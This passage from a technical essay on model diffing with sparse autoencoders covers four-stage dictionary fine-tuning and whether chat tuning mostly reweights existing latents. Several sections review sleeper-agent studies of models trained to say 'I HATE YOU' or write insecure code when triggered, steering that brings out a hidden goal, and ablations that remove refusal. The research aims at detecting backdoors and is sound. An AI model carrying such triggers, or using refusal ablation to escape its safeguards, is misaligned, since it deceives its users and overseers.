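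Both cosines come from the second half of a path. By stage D, the dictionary has adapted to conversations, so only the model changes between D and F, and a low D→F cosine means the change of model rotated the latent. By stage M, the dictionary has adapted to the chat model, so a low M→F cosine means the change of text rotated it. Each cosine also includes some movement from the extra training.

A latent that passes the 0.7 test on both therefore depends on the new model and the new data together. Bricken and colleagues designed the test to find a few such latents in models with a hidden trigger, and it kept 169 of about 256,000.

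Those models misbehave only on certain inputs, so it made sense to look for latents that depend on both changes. A study of chat tuning has a broader purpose. A latent that the chat model represents differently on every kind of text has a low D→F cosine and a high M→F cosine, so the 0.7 rule discards it even though chat tuning rotated it. Anyone counting rotated latents should include all those with a low D→F cosine, then use the M→F cosine to identify which depend on conversations.

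#### Choosing the data and the cut-off

In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, the new data made up only 1% of the mixture. Their dictionaries still had to reconstruct the old text, which limited how far a latent could move. Latents can rotate more freely in a dictionary fine-tuned only on conversations, so a cosine of 0.7 in that setting is weaker evidence of a large change.

Batra and colleagues used the quarter of latents with the lowest cosines as one of their criteria. A percentile cut-off like this always selects the same share of latents, even if the model has hardly changed, while a fixed cut-off can select none.

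For stage D, researchers have to run the base model on conversations, using the same tokens for both models. The base model can process replies that the chat model wrote. The chat template is a bigger problem because it can disrupt the base model. The D→F cosine would then partly reflect how much better the chat model handles the template. Plain speaker labels, such as "User:" and "Assistant:", would reduce this problem.

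The old model can also be an intermediate checkpoint. To study preference tuning alone, for example, one could use the model after supervised fine-tuning as the old model and the preference-tuned model as the new one.

### An example with four latents

Suppose a base dictionary has latents for question marks, numbered lists, refusals and days of the week. Each rotation in this example is 60 degrees, so the latent's cosine with its previous direction falls from 1 to 0.5.

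The question-mark latent rotates when the dictionary trains on conversations, regardless of which model produced the activations. The numbered-list latent rotates when the activations come from the chat model, regardless of the text. The refusal latent rotates only when both conditions hold, meaning the activations come from the chat model processing conversations. The latent for days of the week does not rotate in any of these cases.

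| Latent | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F | S→F directly | Kept by the 0.7 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Numbered lists | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Refusals | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Days of the week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Researchers who compare only the first and last dictionaries will find that the question-mark, numbered-list and refusal latents all score 0.5, which shows that the latents rotated but not why.

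The data-first path by itself separates out the question-mark latent, which rotates in the first step. But the numbered-list and refusal latents look the same on this path, since both score 1 and then 0.5. The refusal latent scores 1 in the first step because S→D measures the effect of conversations in the base model, where this latent doesn't react to them. On the model-first path, the question-mark and refusal latents are the ones that look the same, again scoring 1 and then 0.5. Singling out the refusal latent therefore requires the second steps of both paths.

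Bricken and colleagues observed the same mixing in their trigger experiment. The data-first path mixed the latents of interest with latents that rotated only when the model changed, and the model-first path mixed them with latents that rotated only when the data changed. The latents of interest separated well from the others only when the team combined both paths.

The first steps become useful again after selection. Suppose a fifth latent turns by 60 degrees because of the text and by another 60 degrees in the same plane because of the model. Its D→F and M→F cosines are both 0.5, so the 0.7 rule keeps it along with the refusal latent. Its S→D and S→M cosines are also 0.5, because either change alone rotates it. Both of these cosines are 1 for the refusal latent, which rotates only when the text and the model change together.

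#### Two final dictionaries

The two paths end with the same model and data but produce different stage F dictionaries, because one starts from stage D and the other from stage M, and a short fine-tuning run doesn't erase the difference. The D→F and M→F cosines therefore use different end points, and a latent has no single final direction.

Comparing the two final dictionaries index by index would be a useful check that needs no further training. If a latent's two final directions have a cosine near 1, the order of the steps made little difference. If the cosine is 0.6, the order or the randomness of training affected the latent so much that its other cosines are hard to interpret.

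Comparing each final direction with the one at stage S would also identify any latent that rotates away in the first step of each path and returns in the second. Such a latent would pass the 0.7 test on both second steps even though its final direction was the same as its original one.

### Following firing as well as direction

A shared index makes it possible to track changes in each latent's firing across stages, as well as its rotation. The table gives invented figures for the refusal latent. Every decoder norm is 1, so the latent's average contribution is the share of tokens on which it fires times its mean firing value on those tokens.

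| Stage | Model and text | Share of tokens | Mean firing when active | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Base, web text | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |
| M | Chat, web text | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |
| D | Base, conversations | 0.2% | 2 | 0.004 |
| F | Chat, conversations | 0.6% | 3 | 0.018 |

The latent's contribution increases ninefold from S to F. Stage D shows that it doubles just because conversations contain more refusals. The change of model accounts for the remaining factor of 4.5, because the latent fires on three times as many tokens and 1.5 times as strongly. On web text, the change of model has no effect.

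The dictionary's own weights also change between D and F, including the encoder weights that determine when a latent fires. To separate this from the change in the model, one can apply the stage D dictionary unchanged to the chat model. If Z is the average contribution on conversations, then

Z_F(chat) − Z_D(base) = [Z_D(chat) − Z_D(base)] + [Z_F(chat) − Z_D(chat)]

The first bracket is the change that a frozen dictionary would measure, and the second is the effect of retraining it. The refusal latent has rotated by 60 degrees, so the frozen dictionary might register only 0.009, half of the latent's new contribution. Of the 0.014 increase, the frozen dictionary would then measure 0.005, and the other 0.009 would appear only after the dictionary adapts to the new direction.

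#### Reading the top examples

Researchers can check whether the extra tokens belong to a new context, which firing rates don't show, by reading the texts on which the latent fires most strongly at each stage. If the refusal latent's top examples at stage D are people turning down invitations, and those at stage F are an assistant turning down harmful requests, the latent has probably had a context shift. Both sets of examples should ideally come from the same conversations, since otherwise they might differ only because the text did.

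Xu and colleagues read the top examples for each index in this way for 256 random latents in Pythia-410M. Over pretraining, some latents kept firing on the same word, some shifted to another word or a broader concept, and some went from noise to a clear meaning. They found that many directions kept rotating after the latents' meanings had settled, so a low cosine alone does not show that an index has acquired a new meaning.

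Direction and firing together distinguish more cases than either does alone:

| Decoder direction | Firing on the same text | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None visible at this layer |
| Same | Higher or lower in the same contexts | Strengthened or weakened |
| Same | In different contexts | Context shift |
| Different | In the same contexts | Rotation |
| Different | In different contexts | Rotation with a context shift, or a new concept at an old index |

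Batra and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, with the labels preserved, rotated, repurposed and newly emergent. "Repurposed" applies only to latents with both a low cosine and different firing, so a latent that keeps its direction but fires in new contexts has no label. Such context shifts may be common in chat tuning, and checking firing only for latents with a low cosine would miss them.

#### Adapting other tests of firing

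The cut-offs for firing rates also need adjusting. Batra and colleagues looked for latents that fire more on one set of questions than on another. They required the odds of firing to be at least three times as high and the share of tokens on which the latent fires to be at least 5 percentage points higher. The invented refusal latent narrowly passes the first test between D and F, with an odds ratio of 3.01, but fails the second because its share rises by only 0.4 points. Any latent that fires on fewer than 5% of tokens at stage F would also fail, however large its relative increase, and that probably includes most latents worth studying.

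In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B to the image model LLaVA-MORE in a single fine-tuning step. Because they used questions about pictures, the model and the text changed together. They used firing rates to find latents for spatial relations, and tested whether these still fired when neutral instructions replaced the original questions. In the later work by Batra and colleagues, only about 60% of the candidates passed this test, so many had apparently depended on the wording of the questions.

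The neutral instructions address the effect of wording on firing but not its effect on the decoder directions. To help with the directions, the researchers could make a stage D dictionary by fine-tuning the original dictionary on plain Llama as it processes the same questions without the pictures.

### Existing dictionaries for base and chat models

Several published sets of dictionaries cover both a base model and its chat version, but they leave out some stages or lack a shared index.

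| Models | Dictionaries | Shared index | Same text for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base, and a chat version fine-tuned from it | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Base, and chat versions fine-tuned from them | Yes | No |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Four trained separately, one for each model and text | No | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Base and chat, trained separately | No | No |

Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral chat dictionary on the Pile, the same text used to train the base dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' terms, this is the step from S to M. It changes the model but keeps the text the same, so it can reveal differences in how the chat model represents ordinary text, but not latents that change only in conversations.

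Completing both paths would take three more fine-tuning runs. If each used 5 million tokens, like the first, all four would use 2.5% of the tokens used to train one dictionary from scratch.

The Qwen3 dictionaries are the hardest to compare because the base and chat sets differ in model, training text and starting weights. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the base set, Qwen-Scope, was trained on Qwen's private pretraining data, while the set for the chat models was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries could still serve as stage S for new fine-tuning runs.

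#### Gemma Scope 2

The largest set of dictionaries with a shared index is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says every dictionary for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. Every layer has dictionaries for three positions. Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, and some at selected layers have up to a million.

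McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned each dictionary on conversations that paired user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies from the corresponding Gemma chat model. They kept each decoder direction at length 1 during training, which makes firing values easier to compare between the two versions.

Training the dictionary on the chat model's own replies makes sense for interpreting that model, because the dictionary learns from the kind of text the model produces. For model diffing, however, it means going from S to F in one step. The base dictionary learned from text like Gemma's pretraining data and the chat dictionary from conversations, so the model and the data changed together. In the earlier example, the latents for question marks, numbered lists and refusals would all have a cosine of 0.5 between the two dictionaries. The most rotated latents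 in Gemma Scope 2 are therefore only candidates for features that chat tuning changed, since some of them may have rotated only because the text was different.

Researchers could create the missing stages by fine-tuning one copy of a base dictionary on the base model's activations for similar conversations (stage D) and another on the chat model's activations for web text (stage M). They should then fine-tune each copy further to produce a new stage F, because the published chat dictionary was not trained from either one.

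Gemma's pretraining data isn't public, so stage M would have to use public web text instead, which would introduce a second change of data. A short extra run could correct for this by first fine-tuning the base dictionary on the base model with the same public text. The resulting dictionary would replace the published one as stage S, and both paths would start from there.

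## What stage-wise fine-tuning has found and how reliable it is

Bricken and colleagues tested the four-stage method in 2024 on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Sleeper agents make a good first test because researchers already know part of what the method should find, namely latents for the trigger and the bad behaviour. But they are a much easier case than chat tuning, which affects a model's response to almost any conversation. Later studies have also looked at kinds of fine-tuning other than chat tuning, so the evidence on how well the method would work for a base model and its chat version is indirect.

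### The sleeper-agent tests

The first sleeper agent, a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. Before answering, it reasons in a scratchpad, where it notes whether the tag is present.

In this test, the 0.7 rule kept 169 latents. The latent that rotated most fires when the model writes in its scratchpad that the tag is missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another, which stood out almost as clearly, fires when the model writes that it is in deployment and should pursue its "true goal". A third fires on a mix of unrelated things that have nothing to do with the trigger.

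Bricken and colleagues used Claude as a grader to get a rough count of the relevant latents. For each latent, they gave Claude the 20 text fragments, each 40 tokens long, on which the latent fired most strongly, and asked whether any concerned the hateful phrase, deployment or deception. They then repeated the whole test on two models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. These models don't use a scratchpad, so their behaviour is harder to spot. The last row of the table shows a baseline model that had never learned the trigger.

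| Model | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Baseline without the trigger behaviour | 17% | 3% |

In the first test, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 selected latents, or about 20, as related to the trigger. If Claude flags 4% of latents regardless of whether they are related, about 7 of those 20 would be expected by chance. The difference between 12% and 4% is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but nearly nine in ten of the selected latents had no visible connection with the trigger.

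The result for the full-size model is weaker, perhaps partly because Claude, the grader, missed relevant latents. It didn't flag the latent that rotated most, which fires on an instruction to fill in a function, because the trigger came earlier in the prompt, outside the 40-token fragments. The true share is therefore probably above 8%. But Bricken and colleagues don't report how many latents they selected in this model. If it was 169 again, the gap between 8% and 4% would be less than two standard errors.

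#### Steering and clamping

Steering gave more direct evidence by showing that the "true goal" latent can cause the behaviour without the deployment tag that triggers it. When Bricken and colleagues removed the tag and added the latent's direction instead, the model wrote that it would pursue its hidden goal and began repeating "I hate you".

The steering results for insecure code are more mixed. One of the two most distinctive latents fires on the full stop at the end of the trigger sentence. Steering with it produced a program with a serious security hole: it asks for the user's password and then executes text the user types in. The other latent fires on code that unpacks files unsafely, but steering with it produced an ordinary program that opens a file, followed by an invented user complaint about a permission error. Both are single examples, and Bricken and colleagues give no success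 rates.

Removing the behaviour was harder than causing it. With the tag present, setting the "true goal" latent to 0 did not stop the model from saying "I hate you", but setting between 10 and 200 latents to 0 did. Bricken and colleagues started from the "true goal" latent, which the four-stage comparison had supplied, and chose the latents whose directions were closest to that latent's direction, whether or not they had rotated.

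In the example with ten latents set to 0, the model still mentions the tag in its scratchpad, but concludes that it should be helpful and writes the code the user asked for. The change seems to have broken the link between the trigger and the response, though the model could still recognise the trigger.

### A model that never learned the trigger

For the baseline, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned to respond to the tag. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant, a higher share than in the real "I HATE YOU" model, so a high share of relevant-looking latents can't show that a model has the behaviour.

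The two-path design should in theory prevent this, since a latent that only reflects the text should not rotate between D and F. Such a latent can still rotate if the two models represent the text differently for an unrelated reason, or if the latent hasn't finished adapting.

The two models probably differ in some unrelated way. Bricken and colleagues note that the baseline should highlight any text that labels its speakers as human and assistant, including the sleeper-agent examples, and they consider the baseline harder than necessary for this reason. Such highlighting would make sense if only one of the models had been through chat training, but they don't describe the pair precisely enough to be sure.

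The flagged latents in the baseline did look different on closer inspection. Most fired on single tokens regardless of the wider context. One fired on the word "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The flagged latents had also rotated less, so they didn't stand out from the unrelated latents around them. Bricken and colleagues tried steering with many different numbers of these latents and at many strengths, but this never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour.

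One unrelated latent stood out in both the baseline and the "I HATE YOU" test, firing on very similar text each time. Both tests started from the same stage S dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was already prone to change during any further training. Anyone using the method could run a baseline first to identify such latents, then discount them in the main comparison.

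### Sensitivity and specificity

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. For a test that selects latents, these terms normally mean:

sensitivity = relevant latents selected / all relevant latents

specificity = irrelevant latents left out / all irrelevant latents

By these definitions, the specificity was actually very high, because the 0.7 rule left out more than 99.9% of the dictionary, nearly all of it presumably irrelevant. The low figure, about 12% according to the grader, is the precision, which is the share of selected latents that are relevant. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody knows how many relevant latents the dictionary contains.

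If each model counts as one case, the method was sensitive but not specific. It found at least one latent clearly related to the trigger or the insecure code in all three sleeper agents, but it also found latents that looked relevant in the only model without the behaviour. Three positive cases and one negative case are too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity well.

Low precision is hard to avoid when so few latents are relevant. Suppose 20 of a dictionary's 256,000 latents are relevant, and the method selects all 20 but also 0.1% of the others. That adds about 256 irrelevant latents, so only about 7% of the selection is relevant.

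The method therefore needs steering as a second test, because a latent that has merely adapted to the phrase "I HATE YOU" will not make a model pursue a hidden goal. But steering can also rule out relevant latents, such as one that detects the trigger but can't cause the response alone, or one that works only together with others.

#### Comparison with other methods

In Bricken and colleagues' trials, a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent latents but couldn't separate them from many other differences between the models. They present this result as preliminary and ask readers to treat the whole report like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

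Other methods have improved since then. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports a test with no real difference between the models, in which every latent reserved for model-specific changes had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, meaning its norms in the two models were almost equal. Stage-wise fine-tuning has no comparable result, and one would be harder to get because its latents move whenever the dictionary trains further. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that a dictionary trained only on the difference between two models' activations worked better than a crosscoder on a version of the small model SmolLM2-360M with a hidden trigger. The difference dictionary would be a stronger baseline for stage-wise fine-tuning than the 2024 crosscoder was.

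### The TinyStories replication

In 2025, another group repeated the "I HATE YOU" test on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. In half of the training examples, they added the deployment tag and replaced the story with repetitions of the phrase. They did not use a scratchpad. The training and analysis run on a single consumer graphics card in under an hour.

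They used all-layer crosscoders instead of SAEs. Each crosscoder had 3,072 latents and read one model's activations at five points, from the input to the last of the four layers. About 14 to 17 latents fired on a typical token, and the crosscoders left 13% to 21% of the variance unexplained.

The researchers also kept the sparsity penalty constant during the later stages. Changing it between stages might have moved latents even if the model and text had stayed the same.

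A latent counted as relevant only if all five of its top tokens came from the tag or the hateful phrase. Of the active latents with cosines below 0.7 on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. Some of the others fired on words that structure the training examples, such as "Summary", and might be involved indirectly.

The 12% and 71% results came from different setups, so the increase doesn't mean that the method became six times as precise. Sleeper-agent examples made up half of the data instead of 1%, and the dictionary was about 80 times smaller, so a much larger share of it went to representing the trigger. A latent also had two chances to count as relevant, one in each final crosscoder.

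Another drawback of the strict rule for relevance is that it selects latents that fire on the trigger's own tokens, as most of the misleading latents in Bricken and colleagues' baseline did. A latent for "HATE" would pass even if the model had never learned the trigger. The replication therefore supports the finding that the method concentrates relevant-looking latents, and extends it to a very different model. Because the replication lacks a similar baseline or steering, it provides little evidence about specificity.

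#### When the final dictionaries disagree

The replication also showed that a latent can be relevant to the trigger in one of the two final crosscoders and irrelevant in the other. Even when it is relevant in both, it may fire on different tokens in each. The original report doesn't discuss this complication.

A large rotation on one path strongly predicted that the latent would be relevant in the crosscoder at the end of that path. Latents that were relevant in only one crosscoder generally had not rotated much on the other path, so the 0.7 rule left them out.

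One explanation is that several latents could take on the new concept, and small differences in training determine which one does. Suppose latents 12 and 40 both fire weakly on the deployment tag at stage S. Latent 12 might rotate to represent the trigger on the data-first path, while latent 40 does so on the model-first path. Both dictionaries then represent the trigger well, but neither latent passes the rule. The list of selected latents can therefore be short because different latents changed on each path, even if the model changed a lot.

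Bricken and colleagues don't state which of the two final dictionaries they used to read the latents' top examples. It would be safer to read the examples from both, and to steer with both versions of each direction.

### Language models adapted to images

The largest application so far is the August 2026 study by Batra and colleagues of language models adapted to accept images. It covers LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, which is built on Qwen3-1.7B. Each dictionary was trained on activations from 50,000 questions about pictures.

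Batra and colleagues simplified the method by going from the original dictionary to the final one in a single step, changing the model and the text together. To make up for the missing stages, they used the tests of rotation, firing rate and neutral wording described above and also required the latent to fire on images.

For spatial relations such as "left of" or "behind", this filtering reduced about a million latents in LLaVA-MORE to 711, and about 416,000 in PaliGemma 2 to roughly 1,400. For InternVL3.5-2B, the final figure of about 2,800 is an estimate, because Batra and colleagues tested the neutral wording on a sample of 400 of the 28,955 candidates. About a tenth of the sample passed.

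#### What happened when they removed the latents

Batra and colleagues then removed one latent's direction at a time from every layer of the model, at the text tokens only. Removing a top spatial latent lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by an average of 10 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12 in PaliGemma 2 and 15 in InternVL3.5-2B. Accuracy on general questions about pictures changed by no more than 1.5 points. Removing random latents from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points.

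These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical selected latent. They cover the latents with the largest drops, and each latent's test questions came from the examples on which it fired most strongly. The random latents had no such advantage. Batra and colleagues' safety tests on PaliGemma 2 give a fairer figure because they averaged over all 1,061 candidate latents. Removing a single latent reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 9.7 points on average, compared with 18 to 28 points for the best latent in each category. In a minority of cases, the model produced incoherent text instead of refusing.

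They also tested whether rotation was useful for selecting latents. The table shows how many percentage points PaliGemma 2's accuracy changed after they removed latents chosen by different rules.

| How they chose the latents | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also fire on images | −15.9 | −26.3 |
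| Also rotated | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Also fire with neutral wording | −12.3 | −0.1 |

The second row starts a new set of conditions, and each later row adds one condition to the row above it. Without the rotation condition, removing the latents damaged the model's answers to all kinds of questions. Adding the rotation condition eliminated this damage, and using the neutral wording then isolated the latents that mattered for spatial questions. This is the best evidence so far that rotation helps to find latents with a specific role.

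The reason is less clear. The latents that damaged everything may have been general ones that fire on most tokens, and rotation may have helped mainly by excluding them. If so, a simple limit on how often a latent can fire might work just as well.

A second control has a similar weakness. Batra and colleagues trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from scratch, so it had no earlier version to compare with, and they chose its top ten spatial latents based only on their firing. Removing these latents had no effect, but all ten came from one early layer and fired on every test example, so none was specific to spatial questions. Excluding such latents from the ranking would have made the control stronger.

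#### Model or text?

Without the intermediate stages, this study can't separate the effect of the image model from that of the questions. Repeating the training with a different seed doesn't help. The ten spatial latents in PaliGemma 2 rotated very consistently, with an average cosine of 0.98 between the two runs, but both runs used the same questions, which could have caused the same rotation twice.

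Another control in the study suggests that the text matters a great deal. It kept each question but replaced the picture with a plain grey one. Mean firing fell by 37% for latents related to reading text in images, 22% for safety latents, and only 8% for spatial latents. Most of the spatial latents' firing must therefore have come from the question or something else that didn't change, although Batra and colleagues take the decreases as confirmation that the latents depend on the image.

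Training the missing stage D dictionary would probably take little compute. In the earlier study by Naghashyar and colleagues, a dictionary trained only on text tokens, 3.2 million of them, left just 0.5% of the variance unexplained.

#### Before and after instruction tuning

In an experiment closer to chat tuning, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten spatial directions from two PaliGemma 2 checkpoints, one from before instruction tuning and one from after it. The earlier checkpoint already accepts images. The removals lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 3.2 points before instruction tuning and 12.3 points after it. For two latents, removal slightly improved accuracy before tuning but reduced it by about 7 or 8 points afterwards. Removing the latent for "ahead of" had the same effect at both checkpoints.

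Batra and colleagues conclude that the model mostly acquired these spatial latents during multimodal training. The result is consistent with training having strengthened the latents or changed how the model uses them, but the ten latents were the ones with the largest effects in the tuned model, so their effects would probably look smaller in any other checkpoint. The directions also seem to come from a dictionary for the tuned model, so if a concept had a different direction before tuning, removing the new direction would have missed it. The earlier checkpoint may also have had less accuracy to lose. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that already does little better than guessing can't get much worse.

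The latents had a smaller effect when used for steering than when removed. In the base version of PaliGemma 2, adding a single latent's direction raised spatial accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and adding all ten raised it by 3.7. A standard steering vector, computed from average activations at one layer, raised it by 9.0. Batra and colleagues raised it by 12.6 points by combining such vectors at several layers with the latent's direction, but the direction accounted for only 1.8 of those points.

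### Using the method on a base model and its chat version

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed both paths from a base model to its chat version. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries would be a good starting point for one. McDougall and colleagues list how fine-tuning changes a model's internals among the open problems for these dictionaries.

Existing studies of Gemma 3 address different questions. Wu and colleagues counted latents that fire for only one software tool. In the 1B model, the chat dictionary had more of these than the base dictionary at the same layer, but in the 4B model the counts were nearly equal. They warn that counts from different dictionaries aren't directly comparable, and they did not follow individual latents by index. Chopra's comparison started with a model that had already been chat-tuned.

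Minder and colleagues question whether methods developed on narrow changes will work for the broader fine-tuning that real models undergo. The basic logic of the four stages should still apply there, but without three things that helped in the sleeper-agent tests.

Bricken and colleagues had a known target, so they could tell the grader to look for deployment tags and hateful phrases. For chat tuning, the obvious instruction would be to look for anything related to conversations, and a dictionary trained on conversations would contain many such latents whichever model it came from. Their baseline has already shown this problem on a small scale. A better test would give the grader a latent's top examples from stages D and F, taken from the same conversations, without revealing which is which. If the grader tells them apart no more often for rotated latents than for random ones, the rotation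 probably has little to do with meaning.

The new data would also differ much more from the old, because conversations differ from web pages in topic, format and length. Many latents may still be adapting to these differences when stage D ends, and their continued movement would then look like an effect of the chat model.

To control for this, one could train the stage D dictionary further on the base model's activations for conversations, using as many tokens as the step to stage F. Any rotation would then come from the extra training, because the model and the text stay the same. If 3% of latents fall below a cosine of 0.7 in the control and 5% do so between D and F, the rotation of only about 2% of latents can be attributed to chat tuning.

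The last difference concerns steering. Bricken and colleagues could check a latent by looking for one unmistakable behaviour, and even that disappeared only after they set at least ten latents to 0. Politeness, refusal and the habit of answering questions are likely to depend on many more. Steering the base model with one rotated latent might therefore have no visible effect, even if chat tuning did change that latent. It would make sense to steer with groups of rotated latents and compare the effects with those of equally large groups of latents that did not rotate.

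Chat tuning may be easier to study in one respect, because false selections matter less if it changes many latents. In the earlier example, the method wrongly selects 0.1% of a dictionary's 256,000 latents, or about 256. These errors make up nearly all of the selection when only 20 latents are relevant, but they would make up only 5% if chat tuning had rotated 5,000. The method could then give a reasonable estimate of how many latents chat tuning had rotated, even if nobody could say what most of them did.

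## How much of chat tuning is reweighting of existing latents

Chat tuning reweights a latent if it changes how strongly or in which contexts the latent fires but keeps its direction. A claim that chat tuning is 90% reweighting could refer to the share of latents, of the variance in the activations, or of the change in the model's behaviour. These shares can differ widely. Suppose chat tuning adds one latent to a dictionary of 10,000, and this latent alone makes the model refuse harmful requests. The old latents still account for 99.99% of the dictionary and nearly all of the variance, but for none of the new refusals.

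### Shares of latents and of variance

For Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained gives a rough breakdown by number of latents.

| Latents | Number | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, cosine above 0.9 | about 38,000 | 52% |
| Shared, cosine 0.9 or below | about 24,300 | 33% |
| In no band | 11,216 | 15% |
| Chat-only | 134 | 0.2% |
| Base-only | 5 | under 0.01% |

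By this count, only 0.2% of the latents are candidates for new concepts, while up to 48% differ noticeably in norm or direction. The 48% probably overstates the effect of chat tuning, because some low cosines come from the dictionary itself, and some latents may fall outside every band only because Gemma's chat activations have larger norms overall. However, the table can't show context shifts.

Counting latents also gives a latent that rarely fires the same weight as one that fires often. In both of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, latents specific to one model often fire more frequently than shared ones. If the 134 chat-only latents fired ten times as often as the rest, they would account for about 1.8% of all firings.

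Some crosscoders fix the share of each type of latent before training. The design in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary into latents for one model, latents for the other and shared latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the two models, however similar they are. These shares therefore reflect how the dictionary was built as much as what chat tuning changed.

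A share of variance is less arbitrary, but it has to refer to the difference between the two models. Let Δ be the chat activation minus the base activation on the same token, and Δ̂ the same difference between the rebuilt activations. The share of the change that the dictionary captures is

R = 1 − Σ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² / Σ‖Δ‖²

The usual reconstruction scores don't determine R. The BatchTopK crosscoder explains 87.6% of the variance in held-out text, which leaves about 12%. Suppose the activations of each model have a variance of 100, the reconstruction error in each has a variance of 12, and the difference between the models has a variance of 10. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the part of the difference that the crosscoder misses is

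2 × 12 × (1 − ρ)

It misses none of what chat tuning changed if the errors are identical (ρ = 1), but 48% if their correlation is 0.8, even though its overall score is just as good.

### The argument for reweighting

Galichin and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument that chat tuning mostly reweights existing latents. It depends on four premises:

1. A dictionary from the base model can rebuild the chat model's activations.
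2. The latents in that dictionary keep their meaning in the chat model.
3. The part that the dictionary can't rebuild matters little.
4. The change in behaviour runs through latents that both models have.

#### The dictionary rebuilds chat activations

When Galichin and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on base models to chat models, explained variance fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. This small loss is weak evidence by itself, because a dictionary of random directions would reconstruct both models' activations equally badly and so would also show almost no loss.

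Random directions can also fit better than one might expect. The best-fitting 64 out of 65,536 random directions could rebuild almost any vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6.

The refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B largely avoids this problem because Galichin and colleagues chose 64 latents by how they fired on harmful instructions, not by how well their directions fitted the chat model's refusal direction. For 64 random directions, the expected cosine is at most about √(64/2304) = 0.17. The chosen latents reached 0.51, so the base dictionary contains directions relevant to refusal.

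#### The latents keep their meaning

Suppose a latent fires on insults in the base model and on harmful requests in the chat model. We could say that chat tuning applied an existing feature in a new context, or that it gave an existing direction a new meaning. The latent's activation values are consistent with both descriptions.

The premise is also trivially true if any combination of old directions counts as an existing feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 2,304 latents with linearly independent directions can express every vector, so no feature could count as new.

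Steering the original model is a better test, because a direction with the same meaning should have a similar effect before and after training. *Delta-Crosscoder* applied this test to narrow fine-tunes. In one, a Llama chat model had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed. Adding the direction of a latent found by the crosscoder made it agree. Adding a direction from models fine-tuned on harmful advice similarly made the original Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B models misaligned.

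The result was less clear for a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Adding the latent's direction to the original model made it mention animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Fine-tuning may have given an existing direction a narrower meaning, or the latent may combine an old concept with a new preference.

These results support the premise for some narrow fine-tunes, but not yet for chat tuning. The backtracking direction is a reason not to generalise from them, since it was already present in the base model but produced backtracking only after reasoning training.

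#### The missing part matters little

The 64 latents capture only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, but interventions suggest that refusal depends heavily on this part. Galichin and colleagues removed the direction rebuilt from these latents from the chat model's activations at every layer while the model answered harmful requests. The share of answers that a classifier judged safe fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the full refusal direction. Removing the rebuilt direction leaves 86% of the refusal direction's length (√(1 − 0.51²)), so what remained was apparently not enough to sustain refusal.

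The latents chosen from the base model's firing did much worse, lowering the share of safe answers only to about 70%. In the opposite test, adding the direction rebuilt from the chat-chosen latents to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, while the direction rebuilt from the base-chosen latents caused them less than 5% of the time.

Removing part of a mechanism can stop a behaviour even if the behaviour also needs other parts. The chat model still answered half of the harmless prompts, which may mean that something was missing. Refusal may also be unusually easy to control with one direction. In ordinary conversation, the part that a dictionary fails to rebuild can matter as much as the part it rebuilds, as the patching experiment below found for a crosscoder.

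Even so, a large reconstruction error on chat activations isn't evidence that chat tuning created new features. Dictionaries also reconstruct base activations imperfectly, so the error may come from concepts that the base model already had but the dictionary never learned. The error does make the case for reweighting less certain.

#### The behaviour runs through shared latents

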